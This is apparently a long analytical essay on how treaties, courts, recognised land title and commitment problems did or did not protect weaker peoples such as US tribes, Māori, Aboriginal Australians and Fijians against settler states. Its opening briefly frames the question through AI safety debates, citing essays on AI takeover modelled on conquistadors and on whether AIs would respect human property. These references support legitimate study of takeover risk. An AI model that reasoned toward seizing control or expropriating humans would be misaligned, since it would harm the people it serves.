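# Which institutions let weaker populations keep rights against far stronger neighbours

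## What it means to keep a right, and how the cases compare

From the sixteenth century to the early twentieth, European empires and the settler states that grew out of them took control of the Americas, Australasia, most of the Pacific and much of Africa. Some of the peoples already living there lost nearly all their land and had no standing in the new courts. Others kept much of their land, or their own government, though they could not have held either by force. The question is how far institutions such as treaties, courts and recognised land title explain the difference. People who study artificial intelligence have begun to ask this too, because they expect AI systems to surpass humans at most tasks that bring wealth or power, which would make humans the weaker party. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, treats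 the Spanish and Portuguese conquests as a possible guide to how AI might seize control. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything, and that AIs that owned property themselves would have reason to leave human property alone. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs could respect one another's property but not humans'.

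A *weaker population* is a people that could not keep its land or self-government against a given neighbour by force alone. The *stronger side* is the state, empire or settler society able to take what that people holds. Both terms describe relative power at a particular time, not the worth of either society, so the same people can be stronger than one neighbour and weaker than another.

### Four measures

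Much of the disagreement about conquest comes from treating the loss of rights as all or nothing. In *48*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2026) raised the historical record with Assadi, who replied that total expropriation (taking everything a people owned, without its free consent) was quite rare. Filan thought that expropriation short of that was common. Both can be right, but showing how requires a graded measure of loss.

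The most obvious measure is the share of its former land that a people still owns or lawfully occupies. This measure is imperfect because the holder of the title and the user of the land may differ. On US trust land, the federal government holds title for the benefit of a tribe or its members, who generally cannot sell or lease the land without federal approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* (2025). Trust land counts as land kept, but its users have less control over it than an ordinary owner would.

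Self-government is the power to make laws, run courts and decide who belongs. In the United States it depends heavily on federal recognition, a formal relationship between the national government and a tribe's government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026) lists 575 recognised tribes, about 40% of them in Alaska. A tribe's court caseload is a rough measure of how much it governs in practice. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that Congress had never dissolved the Muscogee reservation, and Oklahoma's courts extended the reasoning to the Choctaw. Six years after the ruling, the Choctaw courts' caseload had grown by 1,000% (KGOU, *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%*, 2026). The limits of tribal powers are still disputed. An appeals court was due to hear arguments on 17 November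 2026 about the status of the Osage reservation and about Muscogee authority over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*, 2026).

A people can lose its land and still keep the right to use the fish, game, timber or water on it. The third measure is the share of these resources that its members may take, and who sets the terms. Several Oklahoma tribes are suing over who sets the terms, because state officials want tribal citizens to hold state licences when they hunt and fish on reservation land. Law360's *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says* reports that a judge has let the suits go forward.

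Compensation, the fourth measure, is what a people receives when the stronger side takes something. A people that sold everything at a fair price would score well on it and zero on the other three. The Alaska settlement of 1971 shows how much the measures can differ within one case. According to the Congressional Research Service, Alaska Natives gave up claims to more than 360 million acres and received $962.5 million and about 45 million acres. The cash came to less than three dollars for each acre claimed. The land went to new Native corporations, which own it but do not govern it, since they are for-profit companies and generally cannot run courts or police.

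All four measures apply to what people can do in practice, which often differs from their rights on paper. A *formal right* is a right written in law; an *effective right* is one its holder can use. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States set aside the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the exclusive use of the Sioux, who include the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. By 1876 thousands of miners were at work in the hills and the army had stopped keeping them out, so the Lakota had lost the effective right before Congress changed the formal one.

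### The minimum history

In central Mexico and the Andes, Spain conquered large farming populations and lived partly off their tribute and labour. English-speaking settlers in North America, Australia and New Zealand mostly wanted the land itself, and they eventually far outnumbered the people already living there. Diseases new to the indigenous peoples often caused a large share of their deaths, in some places before any settler had arrived. According to *Dams and tribal land loss in the United States*, colonists and later the federal government acquired more than two billion acres from tribes in what is now the United States through laws, treaties, purchases and seizures, often backed by violence or coercion.

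The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Federal Law and Indian Policy Overview* divides US policy into several periods, with some overlap. From 1778 to 1871 the government dealt with tribes by treaty and signed more than 350. Between 1830 and 1850 it also pursued removal, forcing the Cherokee, Choctaw and other eastern peoples to move west of the Mississippi, and from 1850 it confined tribes to reservations. Under allotment, from 1887 to 1934, it broke communal reservations into individual parcels and opened the rest to settlers, and tribes lost about two-thirds of their remaining land. During reorganisation (1934–1953) it stopped allotment and supported tribal governments. During termination (1953–1968) Congress reversed this policy and ended the recognition of about 109 tribes. Since 1968, under the policy of self-determination, tribes have regained control over many of their own affairs. Federal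 policy thus reversed direction three times between 1934 and 1968, while the balance of force between the United States and the tribes hardly moved, so a change in relative strength does not explain the reversals.

### Ten cases

The cases below range from near-total loss of rights to substantial survival. Most involve Britain or a state founded by British settlers. Their related legal traditions make them easier to compare, but the shared British background also limits the comparison.

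| Weaker population | Stronger side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | United States | Lost their south-eastern homeland in the 1830s and most of their western land after 1900; govern a reservation in Oklahoma today |
| Lakota | United States | Lost the Black Hills in 1877; won a money award in 1980, which they refuse to accept; keep smaller reservations |
| Puget Sound fishing tribes | United States | Ceded most of their land in the 1850s; since a 1974 ruling, have a right to up to half the harvestable salmon |
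| Māori | Britain, then New Zealand | Signed a treaty in 1840; lost most of their land by the early twentieth century; have received partial redress since the 1990s |
| Aboriginal Australians (mainland) | Britain, then Australia | Had no treaty with the Crown, and no general recognition of title until 1992; now hold native title, often alongside other users, over large areas |
| Tasmanians | Britain | Lost the whole island by the mid-1830s; descendants survive and have regained small areas since 1995 |
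| First Nations of British Columbia | Britain, then Canada | Kept small reserves, mostly without treaties; one nation won the first court declaration of Aboriginal title in 2014 |
| Fiji | Britain | Ceded sovereignty in 1874; kept more than four-fifths of the land; became independent in 1970 |
| Basutoland (now Lesotho) | Orange Free State, then Britain | Lost much of its best farmland to the Boers; came under British rule in 1868 and kept the rest; became independent in 1966 |
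| Mapuche | Spain, then Chile and Argentina | Stayed largely independent under treaties with Spain; lost most of their territory by the mid-1880s |

A single ranking of these peoples would mislead. The Puget Sound tribes would rank near the bottom for land but near the top for fishing rights. The Lakota have a large, uncollected award of compensation for the Black Hills but have not recovered the land.

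### How much land US tribes lost

Farrell, Burow and colleagues systematically compared the historical and present-day lands of tribes across the contiguous United States in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (*Science*, 2021). The study covered 380 tribes, according to EcoWatch's *Dispossession, Forced Relocation Left Indigenous People to Suffer Ravages of Climate Crisis*. The researchers drew on tribes' own publications and archives, land-cession treaties from 1722 to 1883, and the files of the Indian Claims Commission, a federal body that heard land disputes between 1946 and 1978. They took each tribe's earliest documented location, often the land it held before its last forced move in the nineteenth century, and marked every county where the tribe had territory. For present-day lands, they used census maps of reservations, trust land and some related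 areas.

The study measured the loss in two ways. The first counts each piece of ground once. By that method, tribes had a documented presence on about 7.0 million square kilometres and now have a recognised presence on about 427,000, a fall of 93.9%. The second counts a piece of ground once for every tribe associated with it, so land used by three tribes counts three times, and it gives a fall of 98.9%. The second figure is repeated more often, but the first is closer to what most people mean by the share of land lost.

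The federal government and the states recognise no land base for 42.1% of the tribes. The rest hold on average 2.6% of their historical area, but the median is only 0.4%, so a minority of tribes kept far more than was typical. No tribe in the data has more land than it had before. Present-day lands also get about 23% less rain and are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas basins. The results for farming are mixed, since present-day lands are also lower and less rugged.

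These percentages are more exact than the underlying records allow. The historical figures count a whole county even if a tribe's territory covered only one corner of it, while the present-day figures use precise boundaries, which exaggerates the loss. But the historical record also omits some smaller and unrecognised tribes, and Farrell and colleagues think it probably understates how much land Indigenous peoples once held. The present-day figure doesn't measure ownership, since it includes the Oklahoma Tribal Statistical Areas, census districts in which non-Native owners hold much of the land. Another Congressional Research Service briefing, also titled *Tribal Lands*, puts the surface land in trust for tribes and their members at about 55 million acres (roughly 223,000 square kilometres), about half the area in the census maps. Any reasonable correction still leaves a loss of around nine-tenths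 or more.

The study compares only land, at only two points in time, so it cannot explain why one tribe kept a tenth of its territory and its neighbour kept none.

### Why causes are hard to establish

Ten cases are very few for comparing explanations such as title, treaties, courts, trust duties, constitutions and outside protectors, especially since most of the cases had several of these at once. Adding more cases would help only somewhat, because the surviving evidence over-represents peoples that kept a government, a land base and lawyers. Those that lost all three may have left too few records to be counted.

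Federal recognition of tribes shows how this happens. A group applying to the Interior Department must prove, among other things, that it has existed as a distinct community since 1900 and that outsiders have identified it as Indian since then. The Congressional Research Service notes that some groups in Virginia struggled to do so because a 1924 state law allowed people to appear in official records only as "colored" or "white". Since 1980 the department has approved 18 petitions and denied 34. Some of the denied groups may have had no good claim. Others may have lost the proof along with their rights, and a study of recognised tribes would miss them.

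Disease and settler numbers also complicate the comparison, because they varied along with the institutions. Britain annexed both Fiji and New Zealand, each had chiefs with whom officials could negotiate, and neither people was far ahead of the other in technology. Yet Fijians kept most of their land and Māori did not. Assadi suggests that the degree of expropriation tends to follow the gap in sophistication between the two sides, but that gap cannot explain this difference. Colonial land law might explain it, and so might the number of settlers, since in 1874 New Zealand had about 300,000 and Fiji roughly 2,000. Disease alone looks like a weaker explanation, because a measles epidemic killed at least a fifth of Fijians in 1875 and they still kept most of their land.

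Institutions are also partly a result of strength. Spain made treaties with the Mapuche after failing to conquer them. If only peoples who could fight got treaties, then treaties will appear to protect land even where fighting was what protected it. This is probably the most serious difficulty in comparing the cases, and careful counting does not remove it.

Finally, the answer depends on the date chosen. In 1910 the Choctaw would have ranked near the bottom on self-government, because they had lost their courts and their land had been divided into individual parcels. The Lumbee of North Carolina got partial recognition from Congress in 1956 and full recognition only in December 2025. Such changes make a single verdict on any people unreliable, but they are also the best evidence available. When a people's rights change sharply within a few decades while its military weakness stays the same,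 comparing its rights before and after shows more about institutions than comparing Fiji with Tasmania.

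## When restraint pays the stronger side

When the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux, its negotiators may have meant it. The gold strike of 1874 then gave the country much more to gain by breaking the promise. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*: the promisor will later gain by breaking its promise, so either it does so or nobody believes the promise in the first place. A perfect lie detector would catch a negotiator who already plans to break an agreement, but it would not solve a commitment problem, because the promisor is sincere at the time. The people tempted to break a promise are often not the ones who made it, and one Congress generally cannot bind the next.

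Fearon makes the same distinction in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In his account of commitment, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. Agreements still fail because one side will have a reason to renege and no third party can stop it.

### The condition for keeping a bargain

Suppose two sides dispute land worth V. A bargain gives the stronger side a share worth s and leaves the rest to the weaker population. If the stronger side breaks the bargain and fights, it wins all the land with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, so on average it gains pV. Fighting costs it c. Breaking its word costs it a further amount, L, which covers everything else it loses by the breach, such as court damages, trade or votes. It does at least as well by keeping the bargain when

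s ≥ pV − c − L

Suppose the land is worth 100 and the bargain splits it evenly, so s is 50. If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost it 30, it can expect 60 − 30 = 30 from fighting. The even split gives it more than that, so the bargain holds even if L is zero. Now suppose the stronger side grows until its chance of winning is 95% and a war would cost it only 10. Fighting then yields 85, and the same split survives only if L is at least 35, even though neither side has lied or changed what it wants.

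On this account, an institution is anything that supplies L. Institutions matter most when the stronger side's chance of winning is 1 and its cost of fighting is 0, because L must then be at least V − s, the full value of what the weaker population holds. A gold strike suddenly raises that value, so a fixed penalty may no longer be large enough.

The condition covers only open war, but in Fearon's model one side can also occupy land and leave the other to accept this or fight. In the first example, the weaker population has a 40% chance of winning. If a war would cost it 10, fighting is worth 30 to it, so it will tolerate any encroachment that leaves it at least 30. The stronger side can therefore increase its share from 50 to 70 without a battle, unless L is at least 20. Squatters and miners often took land this way.

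### Fighting early, and tying one's own hands

A people that expects to become weaker may have reason to attack while it still can. Suppose a piece of land yields 10 a year and is worth 100 in total, because both sides value each year's yield a tenth less than the previous year's. The weaker population has a 40% chance of winning a war for the land today, but only a 5% chance from next year. It would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won, so fighting now is worth 40 − 20 = 20. If it waits, the most the stronger side can offer is this year's whole yield of 10, because from next year war will no longer be worth fighting for the weaker population and the stronger side can keep everything. The weaker population therefore attacks, although some divisions of the land would have left both sides better off than a war. In Fearon's words, such a side "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival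 has grown. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is the total to be shared minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

The stronger side can therefore lose by being free to break its word, and it may want to give up some of that freedom. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) considers a king who borrows money and could refuse to repay it. He may repay so that he can borrow again, but a king at war for his survival cares little about future loans, and early modern kings were often at war. A group protected only by its usefulness can also lose that protection when a substitute arrives, and some kings turned on their lenders once they had better ones. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late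 thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale.

North and Weingast put more trust in rules that prevent a ruler from breaking agreements. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. Economic historians still dispute this evidence. *Constitutions and commitment* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2002) found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and moved in step with Dutch rates, which suggests that the new institutions reassured lenders less than North and Weingast thought. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) defends a revised version of their argument that credits a different set of reforms.

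Even if North and Weingast are right that Parliament made the Crown's promises to lenders believable, the result does not easily extend to conquered peoples. The Crown's creditors were represented in Parliament, which could stop the Crown from breaking those promises. In the settler states, most weaker populations had few votes or none, and the legislature answered to the settlers who wanted their land.

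### Raid or trade

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994, *Journal of Law and Economics*) applied similar reasoning to the American frontier. (Thompson (2025) cites it in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, which models when a superintelligence would trade with humans rather than steal from them.) Settlers and tribes claimed the same land. Each side first decided whether to press its claim or drop it, and if both pressed, they had to bargain or fight. Both would do better to settle, so Anderson and McChesney asked why war became more common.

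Shawn Regan explains in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* that the choice between fighting and bargaining over land depends on which is easier. Better weapons make fighting easier for the side that has them, so that side fights more. Clear land rights make bargaining easier, because a buyer knows whom to pay. Eastern tribes were mostly farmers whose neighbours respected their boundaries. On the Plains, where people followed the bison, boundaries were harder to establish and purchases harder to arrange.

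The evidence is a count of treaties and battles. From the founding of the United States to about 1830, treaties were frequent and battles rare, according to a summary of the article by the International Center for Law & Economics. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney as saying that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and that after the Civil War battles soared and treaties stopped. Federal troops fought 943 engagements with Native Americans between 1865 and 1898, most of them small, according to a count that culture-of-peace.info takes from Weigley.

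Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army. Before it existed, settlers who wanted a tribe's land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a reason to negotiate. A permanent army did the fighting for them and created a profession whose members gained from war, through promotion and larger budgets, even when the country lost by it. Regan quotes General Sherman complaining in 1866 that he could not see how to make "a decent excuse for an Indian war". The remark fits the theory, but it also implies that Sherman expected some penalty for fighting without an excuse.

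However, treaties could also involve force, which weakens the count. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) notes that tribes signed many treaties under duress. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) rebuilds the model to allow for this. In this version, the settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and driving off game. The Indigenous people then choose how far to resist. Finally, the government offers a price, and a refusal means war. The settlers use violence to bring the price down, so even a sale without a battle may not be a free exchange. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a similar idea on actual treaties and concluded that the government had used its military superiority to pay less for land.

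One agreement can also add to both the treaty count and the battle count. The Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre. The government failed to pay what it owed, and after a crop failure in 1862 the Santee went to war, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay that leans heavily on Anderson and McChesney. The treaty and the battles are counted separately, although for the Santee they were part of one broken agreement.

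### When someone else pays for the war

The argument about the army rests on a more general one about who pays for a conflict. If land is worth 100, and a war to take it costs 40 and has a 95% chance of success, settlers who must pay for the war themselves expect to gain 55, so they will keep a bargain worth 60 to them. If the national treasury pays 36 of the 40, the same settlers expect to gain 91, and they will break the bargain unless doing so costs them at least 31. For the country, the war still yields only 55, less than the 60 from the bargain. But the treasury's 36 comes from millions of taxpayers, none of whom loses enough to object, while each settler may gain a farm. The settlers so have a strong reason to lobby for the war, and Tierney describes them lobbying very effectively. According to the Independent Institute, railroad companies passed on the cost of taking tribal land in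 the same way.

L therefore has to fall on the people who decide. A fine that the treasury pays twenty years later does little to deter the settlers who wanted the land, or the politicians they elected.

Historians have given reasons to doubt that the standing army was the turning point. Accounts of the theory date the change differently, with Tierney placing it in the Mexican War of the 1840s and Regan after the Civil War. Rockwell (2025), in *War & the Administrative State, 1776–1900*, argues that a real federal administrative state existed from the republic's earliest days and traces its wars back to the Ohio Valley. Windisch (2018), in a doctoral thesis, lists a *weak* army, aggressive settlers and a flawed Indian policy among the things that undermined peaceful expansion after the Revolution. Professional soldiers also sometimes held settlers back. In the 1850s General John Wool, who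 commanded the army's Department of the Pacific, barred settlement on treaty land until the government ratified the treaties, and his successor kept the order in force, according to Access Genealogy's *Indians Want Treaty Enforced*.

These objections weaken the claim about the army more than the claim about who paid. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* points out that settler paramilitaries drew federal money for raids on Indian villages. If so, Washington was already paying for settlers' wars without a large army. Wool's order also fits the claim about who paid. A government that has to pay for a frontier war has a reason to prevent one, and will try to unless the settlers have enough influence to change its mind.

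### After force stopped mattering

Restraint that continued after it stopped benefiting the stronger side is the hardest case for a theory based on self-interest to explain. Allen and Leonard describe how quickly restraint stopped benefiting the United States in the American West. Before about 1870, the United States lacked the power to simply confiscate tribal land, and several Plains tribes used their strength to secure enormous territories by treaty. After the Civil War, federal military strength grew and railroads raised the value of the land. These changes weakened the tribes' bargaining position, and by about 1870 the tribes were refusing to renegotiate. By 1890 they posed no serious threat of violence.

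With the cost of fighting close to zero, the condition implies that the United States should have taken all tribal land unless something else held it back. It took a great deal, especially under allotment, but about a third of the land that tribes still held in 1887 survived that policy, although no tribe could have defended it by force. Part of the explanation may be that settlers did not want this land. Farrell and colleagues found that the land tribes hold today is drier than the land they lost, and poor land needs less protection because its V is low.

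Allen and Leonard argue that the law was also a real obstacle, and that the government worked to get around it. Their evidence comes from homesteading, the policy of giving settlers public land free if they lived on it and farmed it, at first for five years. Of nearly 1.3 million homesteads in sixteen western states, 63% date from after 1895, when the government no longer needed settlers to hold the frontier against armed rivals. It could instead have waited for prices to rise and sold the land. But the government had taken much of this land in ways that a court might later find unlawful. Once families had built houses and farms on it, a tribe that won in court could expect money rather than the land, as if it had been forced to sell.

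Allen and Leonard matched land patents to the history of each area and found late homesteading mostly on land taken from tribes, where the risk of a legal challenge was greatest. The pattern fits their theory but does not prove a strategy. Buyers had to pay at least $1.25 an acre, so any land worth less than that would have gone to homesteaders, whatever its legal status. Allen and Leonard think doubts about title lowered the land's value, but poor soil would also have lowered it.

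If they are right, the law supplied some L, since a government has no need to guard against lawsuits it can ignore. Homesteading then limited L. If a tribe has an even chance of winning 40 in damages for land worth 50, the expected cost of taking the land rises by only 20, and taking it still pays.

The theory explains the later swings in federal policy less well. Policy turned towards tribal governments in 1934, against them in 1953 and back towards them in 1968, and relative strength does not explain these changes. An economist can say that L must have risen and fallen, but if the only evidence for L is the government's conduct, the condition is true by definition and cannot explain that conduct.

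### Conscience or cost

People also keep promises because they think it wrong to break them, which can look like caution from the outside. In the 1780s the frontier commander George Rogers Clark complained that tribes took every kindness from the Americans for timidity, and he wanted a show of force instead (NPS History's *George Rogers Clark* quotes the letter). If the tribes negotiating with the Americans could not tell mercy from weakness, a historian who has only the record of treaties and battles will not do much better. Official statements of purpose are little help. The Indian Peace Commission, which Congress set up in 1867, listed its aims as removing the causes of war, securing the frontier and the railroads, and finding a plan for the Indians' "civilization". Its members could have supported all of these out of benevolence, or mostly to save money.

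A few people with strong convictions can also restrain the stronger side by making it easier for the weaker side to resist. When Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo add activists who support the Indigenous people to their model, the settlers use less violence and pay more for the land, although the settlers' own morals haven't changed. The paper's example is the military veterans who joined the Standing Rock Sioux protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline.

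To separate the two explanations, we need cases where the stronger side's interests changed and moral opinion did not, or the reverse. The Black Hills are close to the first kind. The army stopped keeping miners out within two years of the gold strike, which is very fast for a change of conscience. Changes in who can sue would be another good test. If officials were acting from conscience, they should have treated tribes that could sue no better than tribes that could not, and a new right to sue should have made little difference to their conduct. Private letters would also help if they showed whether officials who expected no publicity argued about what was right or about what the government stood to lose.

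On the evidence here, what the stronger side stood to lose explains when it took land better than conscience does. The reversals of 1934 and 1968 are the best evidence for conscience, but they are weaker than they look, because most American voters gave up almost nothing by supporting tribal self-government. Other fishers did lose a great deal from the 1974 ruling on the Puget Sound tribes' right to salmon, but the federal judge who made it did not share that loss.

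## Legal recognition of land title

A court will make a government pay for taking land only if it first accepts that the land belonged to somebody. *Recognised title* is ownership or occupancy of land that the stronger side's law accepts. Weaker populations usually had their own property rules too. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) describes some North American nations where families held land for generations and others that reallocated it more often. Bison and deer were common property, while a beaver pond could belong to one family. Settlers' courts could ignore these rules, and how much they accepted varied greatly between colonies.

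### Sovereignty, ownership and occupancy

Sovereignty over a territory is the power to make and enforce law there. Ownership of land is the right to use it, keep others off it and sell it to any buyer. A right of occupancy is narrower, because its holder may live on the land and use it, perhaps forever, but cannot freely sell it. A German who buys a farm in Kansas owns it, but Kansas law still governs it. Similarly, Fijians kept most of their land after their chiefs ceded sovereignty to Britain.

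In 1803 the United States paid France $15 million for Louisiana. Lee (2017) points out in *Accounting for Conquest* that France owned very little land there and mostly sold *preemption*, an exclusive right, as against other colonial powers, to acquire the land from the peoples living on it. By Lee's generous estimate, the United States gained practical authority over about 18,000 of at least 811,000 square miles, and it then had to obtain the rest from its occupants. Accounts of American expansion often confuse preemption with ownership and describe the purchase as one of the great bargains in real estate.

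### Johnson v. M'Intosh

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) is the leading American case on what Native occupants could sell. In October 1775 Piankeshaw chiefs sold two tracts along the Wabash River for $31,000 to a group of investors that included the governor of Virginia. Many of the same investors had bought land from the Illinois nations two years earlier for $24,000. According to the facts both sides accepted in court, each sale followed a month of public talks, and interpreters explained the deeds to the sellers.

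The American Revolution kept the investors from taking possession. Between 1781 and 1816 they repeatedly asked Congress to confirm their purchases, without success. About thirty years after the first sale, the Piankeshaw deeded the land again, this time to the United States by treaty (Watson, *Buying America from the Indians*). In 1818 the government sold 11,560 acres of it to William M'Intosh. Thomas Johnson, one of the original investors, had left his share to his son and grandson, who sued to evict M'Intosh.

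Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous court, ruled for M'Intosh. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Title to land depends on the law of the nation where the land lies, so the court had to apply the rules its own government had adopted, not abstract justice.
2. European powers had agreed among themselves that discovery gave the discovering nation the sole right to acquire land from its inhabitants.
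3. The inhabitants remained the rightful occupants, with a legal claim to keep possession, but they could no longer sell to whomever they pleased.
4. Britain's exclusive right had passed to the United States, which alone could end the right of occupancy, by purchase or by conquest.

Marshall added that a private buyer could acquire at most a title under the tribe's own law. The tribe could cancel such a title, and the Piankeshaw had apparently done so when they ceded the land without reserving the investors' share. The Royal Proclamation of 1763 had also forbidden the purchase.

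Marshall called it an "extravagant" pretension to convert the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest. But most American landholders traced their titles to grants that the Crown or the government had made on this basis, and he thought a court of that government could not undo them. "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote. This seriously limits the protection that recognised title gives, because judges on the stronger side may accept a weaker population's claim but refuse to uphold it where it threatens their own citizens' land.

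No tribe was a party to *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, although the case defined the land rights of all of them. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), thinks the dispute was probably feigned.

Marshall compared the Indian right of occupancy to a lease, which can exist alongside a landlord's ownership. Occupancy was more secure than a lease in that it had no fixed end date, but less secure in that the owner could end it by conquest, which an ordinary landlord cannot do.

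### What a sole buyer pays

Suppose land is worth 2 an acre to the people living on it, and settlers would pay up to 10. If several settlers may bid, an offer of 3 loses to an offer of 4, and the price rises towards 10. On 100,000 acres the owners receive close to 1,000,000. If only the government may buy, the owners' only alternative is to keep the land, so the government can buy it for slightly more than 2 an acre and resell it to settlers at 10. The owners then receive about 200,000 and the government gains about 800,000. The owners are no worse off than if they had kept the land, but they get almost none of the profit from selling it.

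Kades argues that the rule in *Johnson* created a *monopsony*, a market with one buyer, by stopping colonists from bidding against each other, and that this was a large part of how the United States acquired a continent cheaply. In Kades's view, colonists adopted whatever rules made expropriation cost them least, and were neither especially cruel nor especially kind.

The price need not fall all the way to 2, because a tribe is also the only seller of its land and might hold out for 6 if it can wait. But the lowest price it would accept can also fall below 2. Kades attributes more of the loss of Indian land to disease and the destruction of game than to war. If nearby settlers drive off the game until the land is worth only 1 to its owners, they may accept a little over 1. If they also see an even chance of losing the land for nothing, they may accept little more than 0.5.

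There was also a good case for letting only the Crown buy Indian land. According to the website Doctrine of Discovery, colonists often bought land from tribes during the first 150 years of English settlement, and speculation and fraud followed. The Royal Proclamation of 1763 reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Indians and banned private purchases. Only the Crown could buy, and only at a public meeting with the nation concerned. The Independent Institute credits the rule with protecting tribes from aggressive land companies, but acknowledges that it denied them competing offers.

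The rule that land could be sold only from nation to nation also settled whose law applied after a sale. When a colonist bought a field inside a tribe's territory, the tribe might think he had come under its jurisdiction, while the colony might think the field had become part of the colony. A sale between nations moved the border as well as the title. Carlos, Feir and Redish report that chiefs from 24 nations agreed to such sales in the Treaty of Niagara in 1764, so the rule was not simply a trick to lower prices. Congress adopted much the same rule in 1790.

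A law could have prevented fraud without making the government the only buyer. It could have required every sale to be public, with an official present and a treaty to fix the new border, while still letting settlers bid. The government would then have given up most of its gain from reselling the land.

### What the United States paid

In 1840 President Van Buren sent the Senate a War Department table of land purchases from tribes since 1795 (*Message from the President of the United States*). The government had bought about 443 million acres for $31.3 million in money and goods, or roughly seven cents an acre. Some tribes also received land in exchange, which the department valued at $53.8 million, mostly at $1.25 an acre. That price was many times the rate the government paid in money and goods for the tribes' land.

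Lee's study covers a longer period and uses government audits of what tribes actually received. Lee identified 222 cessions in the Louisiana territory between 1804 and 1970. The original payments averaged 31.3 cents an acre, but the median was 3.4 cents. The United States had paid France 2.9 cents an acre for the sole right to buy the land from the tribes. Court awards and settlements later added more than $2.4 billion. Almost $1.8 billion of this came from fourteen settlements between 1992 and 2011, covering less than 1% of the area.

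These prices fit the theory of a sole buyer, but they do not prove it. For the land in *Johnson*, the sole buyer paid more per acre than private buyers had. In 1805 the Piankeshaw ceded about 2.1 million acres to the United States for $4,100, or a fifth of a cent an acre. The private investors of 1775 had paid far more in total, but their deed, at three miles to the league, covered some 37 million acres, so they paid less than a tenth of a cent an acre. Their price per acre may have been lower because they were buying a doubtful title that the Crown had already forbidden, and because they bought as a group instead of competing. A proper test would need rival bidders with a secure right to buy, which the rule prevented.

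Tribes' bargaining power was also falling for other reasons. Carlos, Feir and Redish found that even light settlement in a neighbouring county made a cession more likely. They also describe how American officials' view of Indian land rights changed between 1790 and 1830, from full ownership until a tribe chose to sell, to a right of occupancy, and then to occupancy that the government could end without the tribe's consent. A tribe could therefore lose recognised rights while still living on its land.

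### Why Australia recognised nothing and New Zealand did

In 1835 the settler John Batman claimed to have bought a large area around what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal leaders. Governor Richard Bourke declared such purchases void. American courts would have done the same, but Bourke's reason was different from theirs, because he thought the land already belonged to the Crown and the government had no need to buy it either. Britain treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, and paid nothing for almost all of it.

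In New Zealand, which Britain annexed in 1840, officials accepted that Māori owned the land and bought it from them, although they did not recognise Aboriginal ownership in Australia. *Possessing the Pacific* (2007), by the legal historian Stuart Banner, offers several reasons for the difference. The British associated property in land with farming, and they recognised Māori fields as cultivation but not Aboriginal land use. Māori were also better placed to fight a large war. Private buyers in New Zealand had also acquired land from Māori before there was a colonial government, so some settlers' titles depended on Māori ownership. In Australia the government came first and granted land as its own. By the time critics in Britain objected, admitting Aboriginal ownership would have cast doubt on every settler's title.

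It is hard to tell how much each of these causes contributed, because in New Zealand they all favoured the same outcome. The Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, help separate them. The Meriam people of the islands were gardeners with well-defined plots, so by the farming test the law should have recognised their title. But Queensland annexed the islands in 1879, long after the Australian rule was established, and the law gave the Meriam no title. This suggests that a rule about title can outlast the beliefs that first supported it, as long as enough people own land under it.

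Eddie Mabo and other Meriam islanders sued and eventually had the rule overturned. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia held by six votes to one that native title had survived British annexation. A group still holds native title if it has kept its connection with the land under its traditional laws and customs. But a valid Crown grant of full ownership extinguishes that title, so the ruling did not affect ordinary homes and farms. After two centuries of such grants, native title was most likely to survive on land that settlers had not wanted.

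Legal recognition of Māori title in New Zealand did not keep most land in Māori hands. For long periods the Crown was the only lawful buyer, and in 1848 it paid the Ngāi Tahu people £2,000 for a large part of the South Island. Māori later lost much of their remaining land through the sale of individual plots. But when they sought redress, they had deeds and promises to rely on, which most Aboriginal Australians did not.

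### Occupancy without compensation

In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the right of occupancy accepted in *Johnson* did not guarantee tribes compensation. The Tee-Hit-Ton, a clan of the Tlingit people in Alaska, claimed some 350,000 acres. The federal government had sold timber from the area, and the clan sought compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids taking private property without payment.

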